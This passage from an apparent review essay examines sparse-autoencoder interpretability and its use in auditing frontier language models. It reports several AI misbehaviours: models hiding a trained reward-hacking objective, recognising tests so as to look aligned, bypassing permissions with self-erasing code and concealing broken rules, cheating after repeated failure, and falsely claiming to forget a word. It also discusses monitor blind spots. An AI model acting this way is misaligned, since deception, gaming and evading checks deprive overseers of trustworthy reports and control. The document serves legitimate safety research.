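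Some of the features surprised the team. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, but the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled the team until they decoded some of the strings and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

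*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature was active for both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and a picture of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Other features responded to flaws in computer code, flattery, scam emails and deception. When the researchers set the scam email feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write.

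In a small case study, Templeton and colleagues told the model to forget a word. By default, it falsely claimed to have done so. Among the features active just before the answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they increased its activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would be involved. Someone building a detector for lying would probably have started with examples of lies and might never have looked at dilemmas.

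### What a dictionary leaves out

The rebuilt activation is never a perfect copy. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on the language model by replacing the original activation with the copy. At one layer of their smaller model, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly as if the model were choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on GPT-4 with 16 million features, in which using the copy made GPT-4 predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

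Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that much of the reconstruction error is predictable from the activation itself, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some of the structure instead of just dropping noise. An auditor who finds no active feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model has no such concept, since the concept might be in the part that the SAE failed to copy.

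Dictionaries also miss particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. The rarer a concept is in the text, the larger the dictionary must be to have a feature for it. Enlarging the dictionary does not necessarily help, though, because about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

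The text an SAE learns from can matter as much as the size of its dictionary. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, SAEs that learned from general training text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs that learned from chats had one. Missing that feature is a serious omission for a safety audit, and auditors could not detect it from the dictionary's size.

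Even when a concept has its own feature, that feature may miss some examples of the concept. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are, so the "elephant" feature may also encode the first letter. The "e" feature then fails to activate on "elephant" but still works on most other words that begin with "e". Researchers call this feature absorption. A feature for deception could similarly miss one particular kind of deception, and its label would still look right on nearly every example.

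Labels can mislead in other ways. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the passages that activate them most, but their other meanings appear at weaker activations. The team therefore sampled from the whole range of activations, and found that their descriptions fitted strong activations better than weak ones. Peng and colleagues note that a label can be too general but still distinguish the strongest examples from random text, or so specific that it misses moderate examples.

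A correct label is also easy to overinterpret. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. When they asked the model about itself, features for ghosts and for dangerous AI became active, but they noted that a model might use the dangerous-AI feature to explain that it is harmless.

The underlying problem is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, so researchers have no agreed list of true features to check a dictionary against. Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or just useful. Theorists are still studying Elhage and colleagues' toy model, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a stage at which directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out. No dictionary could recover those features from the activations, because the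 network never stored them.

### Did a safety argument ask for it?

People who defend open-ended research can point to dictionary learning as a useful tool that no safety claim had requested. The dates support them.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Olshausen and Field find a sparse code for photographs |
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in toy models |
| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge report on SAEs |
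| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues apply SAEs to small language models |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues publish their 4,096 features |
| March 2024 | Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues apply SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet |
| November 2024 | Goemans and colleagues publish the cyber template |

Researchers had SAEs working on language models about six months before Clymer and colleagues' scheme and more than a year before the cyber template, so neither can have prompted that work. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet came out after the scheme, but scaling up SAEs had been a major priority for the Anthropic team since the previous autumn.

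However, these researchers did have a safety argument in mind, even though they hadn't published a template for it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition was scientifically interesting but that "much of our interest comes from a pragmatic motivation". They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it had no mechanism for doing so. Elhage and colleagues also hoped a full list would reveal "unknown unknowns", since it would cover whatever the network did, including things nobody had thought to test.

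Cunningham and colleagues began their paper with the risk that AI systems might deceive people. They ended it with "an ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features, "thereby providing a guarantee that the model will not perform dangerous behaviours". Templeton and colleagues worried that the method behind the early results might not scale, and would then be "unable to practically contribute to AI safety".

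Curiosity also played a part. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models to understand neurons in larger models, and found the toy models "surprisingly interesting in their own right". Bricken and colleagues wrote, "Ultimately, the goal of our work is to understand neural networks," and their paper mentions safety only briefly. Researchers tend to give reasons in papers that their readers will find respectable, so the stated motives are decent evidence of what they cared about but weaker evidence of why they made each decision.

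No written safety argument produced this research, but the researchers were thinking about safety. The work on language models fits Stokes's idea of use-inspired basic research quite well, but Olshausen and Field's work does not, at least as far as AI is concerned, since they were trying to understand vision.

A defender of backward chaining could even claim this case as a success. Elhage and colleagues start from a claim they would like to make about a model, ask what would let them make it, and find that they lack the ability to list all the model's features. They define a solution to superposition as any method that provides this ability. UK AISI turns gaps into problems for specialists in a similar way.

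I think the resemblance is real, but the claim goes too far.

Researchers had been puzzling over polysemantic neurons since the mid-2010s. Elhage and colleagues set out the safety reasoning near the end of a long paper about geometry and toy networks, but they did not break their claim into parts, say which model it was about, or decide how much evidence would be enough. Researchers switched to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) later, after finding that models without superposition were just as hard to interpret.

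By 2024 the team was also working from the tool to the claims it might support. One possible future claim, Templeton and colleagues suggested, was that suppressing certain features gives high assurance that Claude will not help with chemical or biological weapons. They also said interpretability might one day contribute to an "affirmative safety case" if its findings still held on inputs unlike those the SAE was trained on.

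The original hope, a guarantee that a model contains no mechanism for deception, has fared worst. It requires a complete list of the model's features, and showing that such a list is complete runs into the same difficulty as showing that a list of hazards is complete. Templeton and colleagues were nowhere near a complete list, since their largest dictionary lacked features for two in five London boroughs. They could still look through the features active on a particular answer and notice one they had not expected, as they did with the dilemma feature.

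## How dictionary learning fared against simpler methods

An incomplete dictionary could still be worth having if it let researchers do something that simpler methods could not, but few people had checked this before late 2024. Researchers mostly scored SAEs on how closely they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features, and nobody knew how good that score had to be for the features to be useful. Several teams then compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually did worse.

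### Detecting and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activation and predicts something about the text, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 such yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation, but their sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes used only the SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, typically 16 or 128. They expected this to help because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to pick up coincidences in the training data.

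The researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation examples. With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner who had SAE probes as well as five ordinary methods would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and done slightly worse on average than one who had only the ordinary methods. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, flipping up to half of the labels, or changing the test texts, for instance by translating them. SAE probes did not help on average under any of these conditions.

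One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature, which a language model had labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a "yes" example above a "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase, which could not be predicted from its label.

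The results also depend on how much effort goes into the simple method. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%.

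*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts. For each concept, language models produced 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. Difference-in-means, a very simple rival to dictionary learning, subtracts the average activation of the texts without the concept from the average of those with it. The resulting direction can be used to detect the concept, by taking a dot product with the activations, or to steer the model, by adding it to them.

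To score steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model give each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

| Method | Needs examples of the concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
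|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The 500 concepts were labels of SAE features, so each was supposed to have its own feature. When the researchers chose features using the training texts instead of the labels, the detection gap with difference-in-means shrank by about nine-tenths. The labels were therefore a large part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. But the better-chosen features were no better for steering, and for detection they were only slightly better than counting words.

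### Why the copy cannot beat the original

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with detection. An SAE computes its copy of an activation from that activation and nothing else. Let f be the function that turns the activation x into the copy x̂, and let g be any classifier that works on the copy. Then g(f(x)) is a classifier that works on the original and always gives the same answers. The best classifier for the original must therefore be at least as good as the best one for the copy. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

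I(C; x̂) ≤ I(C; x)

Here I(C; x) is the amount of information x carries about a concept C. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (2, 0.1), harmless ones produce (2, −0.1), and the SAE reconstructs both as (2, 0). No classifier can then tell the two reconstructions apart. The same limit applies to the feature strengths, since the SAE also computes those from x.

Peng and colleagues give this loss of information as a reason for the poor detection results, but it can't be the whole explanation. The inequality concerns the best possible classifier, which no one will find with 50 training examples. A description that leaves things out can make a pattern easier to learn, so it was sensible to try SAE probes on scarce data. Experiments were needed to show that this benefit did not make up for the loss.

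### Removing knowledge

In unlearning, researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave everything else intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that a model got right in all 24 orders of the four options.

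Switching a relevant feature off had no noticeable effect, so the researchers set it to a negative value whenever it became active. In one case, they set a feature for natural selection and adaptation to about −20. The model then changed its answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats from right to wrong, but still did as well as before on unrelated subjects.

Removing more knowledge required changing more features, which increased the side effects. An existing fine-tuning method removed about as much knowledge with less harm to the model's answers on subjects such as history and geography, but the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method did less harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Later papers on the problem include *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

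### Why Google DeepMind cut back

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to basic research on SAEs, in which it had invested heavily. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, had tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with a jailbreak (wording meant to bypass a model's refusals). They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested the probes on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

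Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks they had not been trained on. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 SAE features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

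Smith and colleagues would not have changed course because of this result alone. They also cited the studies of probing, steering and unlearning, and thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simple methods. These studies are not fully independent. Two of the three share authors with DeepMind's announcement, and all three relied largely on Gemma models and the SAEs DeepMind released for them, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model from Meta. These results also don't show how the much larger dictionaries inside AI companies would compare.

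In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. For the first half of the year it tried to improve reconstruction scores, and Nanda doubts that he learned much from this. A better score was hard to interpret because nobody could say what a slightly more accurate reconstruction would let them do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also argues that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones were only slightly better at probing, and the trend was not statistically significant.

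This is good evidence for tying research to tasks, because researchers can learn something specific when a method loses to a rival on a task. DeepMind's team learned that a linear probe, which takes little compute, might be enough to monitor for harmful requests. A developer writing a control argument would want to know that, and someone working backwards from a claim about monitoring would have asked for this comparison at the start. The result is weaker evidence for deriving tasks from a safety argument, because the team picked its task because it was measurable, mattered to other people and seemed likely to suit SAEs.

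### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues noticed that in each of these failures, the researcher began with a concept and wanted to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. They argue that SAEs are much more useful when the researcher does not know which concept to look for. The concept may still be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know in advance that it predicts which headlines people click on.

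Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva and colleagues published in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), which builds on it, sets out three steps. For headlines they would go like this:

1. Turn each headline into an embedding, and use an SAE to turn the embedding into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
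2. Fit a statistical model that predicts clicks from the feature strengths. One option is the lasso, a kind of regression that gives most features a weight of zero and so leaves a short list.
3. For each feature on the list, show a language model some headlines that activate it strongly and some that do not activate it at all, and ask what the difference is. The answer becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

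The researcher can then check the hypothesis on other headlines. Movva and colleagues compared their method with prompting a language model for ideas, with older methods based on topics or short phrases, and with picking features directly from the embeddings. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five people wrote this paper and the one that draws the distinction, so comparisons by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

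This final check makes an unreliable feature much less of a problem. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of headlines mention protests, and 1.3% of readers click on these, compared with 1.0% for other headlines. Suppose also that the feature for protests is active on only 60% of the headlines that mention them and on 1% of those that do not. This makes it a poor detector, but headlines that activate it would still have a click rate of about 1.26%, against 1.01% for the rest. With enough data, the researcher would notice the pattern. After reading the label, the researcher could find the headlines about protests in some other way and measure the effect properly. The same reasoning holds whenever someone can check a discovery without relying on the feature that suggested it.

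Researchers have used the same approach to study language models. One comparison found that the larger of two models was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists differences between the answers of several leading models. Grok-4 asked users for more context much more often than GPT-5 did. The models also differed in how often their answers contained garbled special characters, which few people would think to test for. Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, so it had apparently planned the rhyme. Social scientists are interested too, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) builds SAE features into a framework for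 finding patterns in text.

Simple methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to examine a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, and found that a feature that seemed to tell them apart responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to find misleading formatting differences in their data, but thought they could plausibly have found them without SAEs given more time. An ordinary probe gives only one direction to inspect, while an SAE can separate several patterns at once. SAEs may therefore still have an advantage in messier data, though nobody has shown how large it is.

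### What a template would have measured

A safety argument template usually specifies the concept in advance. If a developer claims that a monitor will catch requests for help with biological weapons, the obvious research task is to detect those requests. If the developer claims that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge, the task is to remove that knowledge. SAEs did poorly on both kinds of task. A funder who looked only at such tasks would have been right to prefer linear probes for them, but might have concluded that SAEs were not worth funding at all.

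The completeness claim is an exception, because SAEs might help a developer find hazards missing from the list. But researchers rarely turn that claim into a research problem, so backward chaining tends to produce the tasks on which SAEs look weakest.

Defenders of tasks can reasonably reply that discovery can be scored too. In a blinded audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers know the goal, so they can mark the answers. Movva and colleagues' method is also scored, by how many of its hypotheses hold up on new data.

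This reply counters the idea that tasks in general are unfair to SAEs. It is a weaker defence of backward chaining, because someone still has to think of commissioning a blinded audit, and a claim about one named hazard would not lead them to it. Such an audit is also limited because the organisers can hide only goals they have thought of, and a model that acquired a strange goal by accident might be harder to understand.

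### Later attempts to close the gap

SAEs have since done better on known concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), the most direct reply to AxBench, attributed SAEs' poor results to the automatic labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They kept the 50 best matches for each site. Steering with these features worked about as well on several sites as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' results, but prompting still worked better.

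The two tests differ somewhat, because Jørgensen and Hansen scored the features that best matched a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues started with 500 concepts and had to use whatever feature went with each. A developer who needs to control one behaviour is in the second situation, and may find that no feature matches it well. The new method also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that they work without it. The results do show that many features affect what the model writes, which makes them more believable as discoveries. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

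### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

In 2026 a critic of DeepMind's new approach argued that it combines two incompatible aims, understanding how a model works and improving a score on some task. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but they compete with people who simply prompt the model or fine-tune it. If higher scores are the only recognised progress, only research that beats those simpler methods will survive, even if other projects taught us more about the model.

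The critic's example was a recent technique in which a second language model describes an activation from the first in ordinary words. The descriptions may be useful to a monitor, but the technique's developers admit that they cannot tell which part of the activation led to a description, and that the second model may describe things that are not there. A good score would not show that anyone had understood the first model.

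The critic is right that a method can raise a score without explaining anything. For example, a linear probe that detects harmful requests almost perfectly does not show how the model represents harm. But researchers can also test understanding. A feature that represents living rooms should be active on the French phrase, and Kantamneni and colleagues learned something about SAEs when it was not. Nanda's team accepts such tests as tasks, so its approach is broader than the critic suggests. The risk is that researchers will mostly choose tasks with a simple score and an obvious baseline, because those are the easiest to set up and report.

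Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, only partly sides with the task-driven camp in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). Potts thinks that AI urgently needs scientific theories and wants interpretability to remain creative and chaotic, but also asks for more concrete wins and says that the field has not come close to making AI safer. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability tools played no part. To vouch for a model's safety, Potts would put most of the near-term effort into trying to make it misbehave, while investing seriously in interpretability over the long term for when such tests begin to fail.

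## How bottom-up tools entered the audits of frontier models

Trying to make a model misbehave reveals little if the model has learned to hide its aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained such a model, then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it. SAEs were among the tools they could use. Later that year, Anthropic used SAEs when auditing a model it was about to release.

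### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues chose an objective based on a weakness in how developers train chat models. People can't score millions of answers, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the chat model to earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, and a chat model could learn to exploit them instead of helping the user.

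*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which later reused the model, describes its training. Marks and colleagues started with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained it on made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences of reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. They used the other five to test whether the model had learned a general aim of satisfying reward models' preferences or only 47 specific habits, and it acted on those five too.

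Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts that bypassed the concealment. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

Some of the prompts worked by taking the model out of its usual role. It had learned to keep its secret when writing as the assistant, so an auditor could ask it to write the user's next message instead. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites results from the original experiment, in which the model revealed something about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when writing as the user and in 11.4% when continuing a third-person description of the assistant.

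The result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it looks, because the training data contained documents that revealed the answer, and the SAE had also learned from them. A feature for reward-model biases could lead an auditor to those documents, but a good search engine could do that too.

### Repeating the game with AI auditors

A human team can play this game only once, since afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly, starting fresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its SAE features. It found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They found that interpretability and data search were key to winning.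 They had developed the agent on this same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one that was not. The successful condition is realistic, since a developer can train an SAE on its own model's data. But a real model might learn a bad goal from many scattered examples, without any document that describes it.

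Sheshadri and colleagues found a more hopeful sign when they rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. After they trained it to resist questioning, prompts that took it out of its role no longer worked. They then tried an existing SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One feature was active when the model showed three of the listed biases, which were adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the study. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

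A single hidden objective is also a narrow test. *AuditBench* (2026) compares how well an AI auditor does with different tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The auditor did best with tools that only vary the prompts or how the model's answers are sampled, not with SAEs or steering. This is a good reason for an auditor with a limited budget to begin with prompts.

### The character behind emergent misalignment

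SAEs did better at explaining a problem researchers had already noticed. Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile to humans, but they could not say what had changed inside it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that change.

They used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, a method known as model diffing. They listed the features that had become more active, then steered with them to see which ones affected behaviour. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had been most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them.

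This suggests that the odd result occurred because the model had learned about villains from ordinary text, and a narrow set of bad examples made it act more like one in general. The feature could also give an early warning. In one experiment, it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the usual test questions did not yet show any misalignment.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues also controlled the effect without an SAE. They subtracted the average activations of a well-behaved model from those of a misaligned one, and used the resulting direction to produce or remove misalignment. But this direction did not come with the quotations from villains that made OpenAI's explanation plausible. This fits the earlier evidence that SAEs are more useful for suggesting a concept than for acting on one the researcher already has.

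### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In September 2025 Anthropic had a practical reason to look inside a model. Its alignment tests included 100 invented situations that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of them Sonnet 4.5 said that the situation looked like a test. Recognising a test, whether or not the model mentions it, is called evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5 might have avoided misbehaving because it was better behaved, or only because it was better at spotting tests.

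Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with an earlier version from late in training. On the misalignment tests, the features whose activity had increased most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety. Some of these increases appeared on the scenario text, before the model had written anything.

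The researchers then steered the model away from this recognition, using ten SAE features and four plain steering vectors. To make a plain vector, they subtracted the model's activation on one sentence from its activation on another, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. Steering with ten random SAE features produced no misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour was not just caused by disturbing the model.

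The highest figure probably exaggerates the effect, because it is the largest of 14 results. If every direction had a true rate of 4%, the highest of 14 independent results would most likely be 7% or 8%. Even so, the original zero clearly depended partly on the model recognising the tests. The effect also varied between tests. Misbehaviour rose to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

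Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement over earlier models. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. In one case it trained a model on data marked "do not use" and wrote that this was breaking the rules. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning, or the directions might have included something about ethics as well as tests. The researchers thought the latter unlikely, given how they had chosen the directions, but could not rule it out.

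SAE features had no clear advantage for steering. In longer, automated conversations, the two directions that caused the widest range of bad behaviour were the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the plain vector for fiction. The researchers also didn't need an SAE to suspect a problem, since the model openly said that it was in a test. The SAE was mainly useful for showing that the model's recognition of tests had grown stronger during training, including where the model had not mentioned it.

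Backward chaining would also have led to this question. The debate sketch includes a separate claim that the model behaves similarly in use, and anyone trying to support that claim would want to know whether the model can recognise a test. But the claim does not include a method for finding out. Anthropic could investigate within a release schedule because others had already spent years developing SAEs and steering.

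### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card in February 2026. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Auditors could therefore no longer rely on the model to mention when it recognised a test. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, did not give a formal assessment. It had seen high levels of stated awareness of being tested in an early version, and expected to learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

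Anthropic now used only plain vectors for steering. One of them made Opus 4.6 moderately more willing to help with misuse, but misbehaviour stayed near zero in the tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic used SAE features for other purposes in the audit, mostly to explain behaviour that had puzzled the staff.

In one case, a tool gave the model a wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported that the tool had said 491. Features for deception were active, which raised the possibility of a deliberate lie. The researchers then made an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how features affect one another and the final output. It showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and had relied more on that result than on the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had written the false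 report. The model had apparently noticed the discrepancy but not planned it, a less alarming conclusion than an auditor would have drawn from the deception features alone.

In another case, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but then wrote 48, and complained that a demon had possessed it. Its training had rewarded the wrong answer to that problem, and a feature for saying "48" was active while it was still reading the question. Anthropic also monitored a feature for panic and anxiety, and estimated that it was active in about 0.5% of episodes in one stage of training. Few people would have listed panic as a hazard to test for, though it is hard to know what an active panic feature means for a model's safety.

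The audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 covered more serious behaviour, and the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris objected to its methods. In two episodes the model broke a rule and hid it. In one, it used self-erasing code to get around a restriction on its permissions, and in the other it widened a margin of error to make a result it should not have had look less suspicious. SAE features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes.

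Anthropic had also used 171 "emotion vectors", directions derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. A vector for desperation became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task, and less active once the model found a way to cheat. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, objects that Anthropic did not report emotion vectors and SAE features together for the episodes that matter most.

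| Behaviour | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Descriptions in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Hiding a broken rule | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Cheating after repeated failure | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The gap matters because the results have two possible explanations. The model may have something that works like an emotion and pushes it to cheat. Or it may represent its situation, such as having few options left, and the desperation vector may detect this only because people describe such situations in emotional language. If the second explanation is right, a monitor based on emotions could miss a model that is calmly hiding what it has done.

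A monitor that reads only a set of directions chosen in advance detects nothing at right angles to all of them. If the activations had 5,000 dimensions, 171 directions would leave at least 4,829 dimensions unmonitored. Anthropic reported that a feature representing unsafe and risky code has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with its nearest emotion vectors. That is more overlap than chance would produce in such a large space, but a single vector with that cosine similarity accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

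Peiris proposes a simple test: running the emotion vectors on the episodes of concealment. If they are inactive while the SAE features are strongly active, the emotion vectors are missing something important. Anthropic may already have the results, but until someone publishes them, the objection shows only a gap in the evidence, not that either explanation is wrong. It still gives auditors a reason to pair a method that starts from a list of concepts with one that doesn't.

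Evaluation awareness has continued to grow. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Turning activations into sentences

SAE features come without labels, but in May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces descriptions directly. It had already used the method in the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview audits. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds an activation, as an SAE does, but uses ordinary text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. It works like this:

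1. Researchers take an activation x from the model they want to study.
2. A copy of that model, the verbaliser, receives x in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and computes an activation x̂.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the squared distance ||x − x̂||² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

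Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ||x − x̂||²) / (average of ||x − x̄||²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

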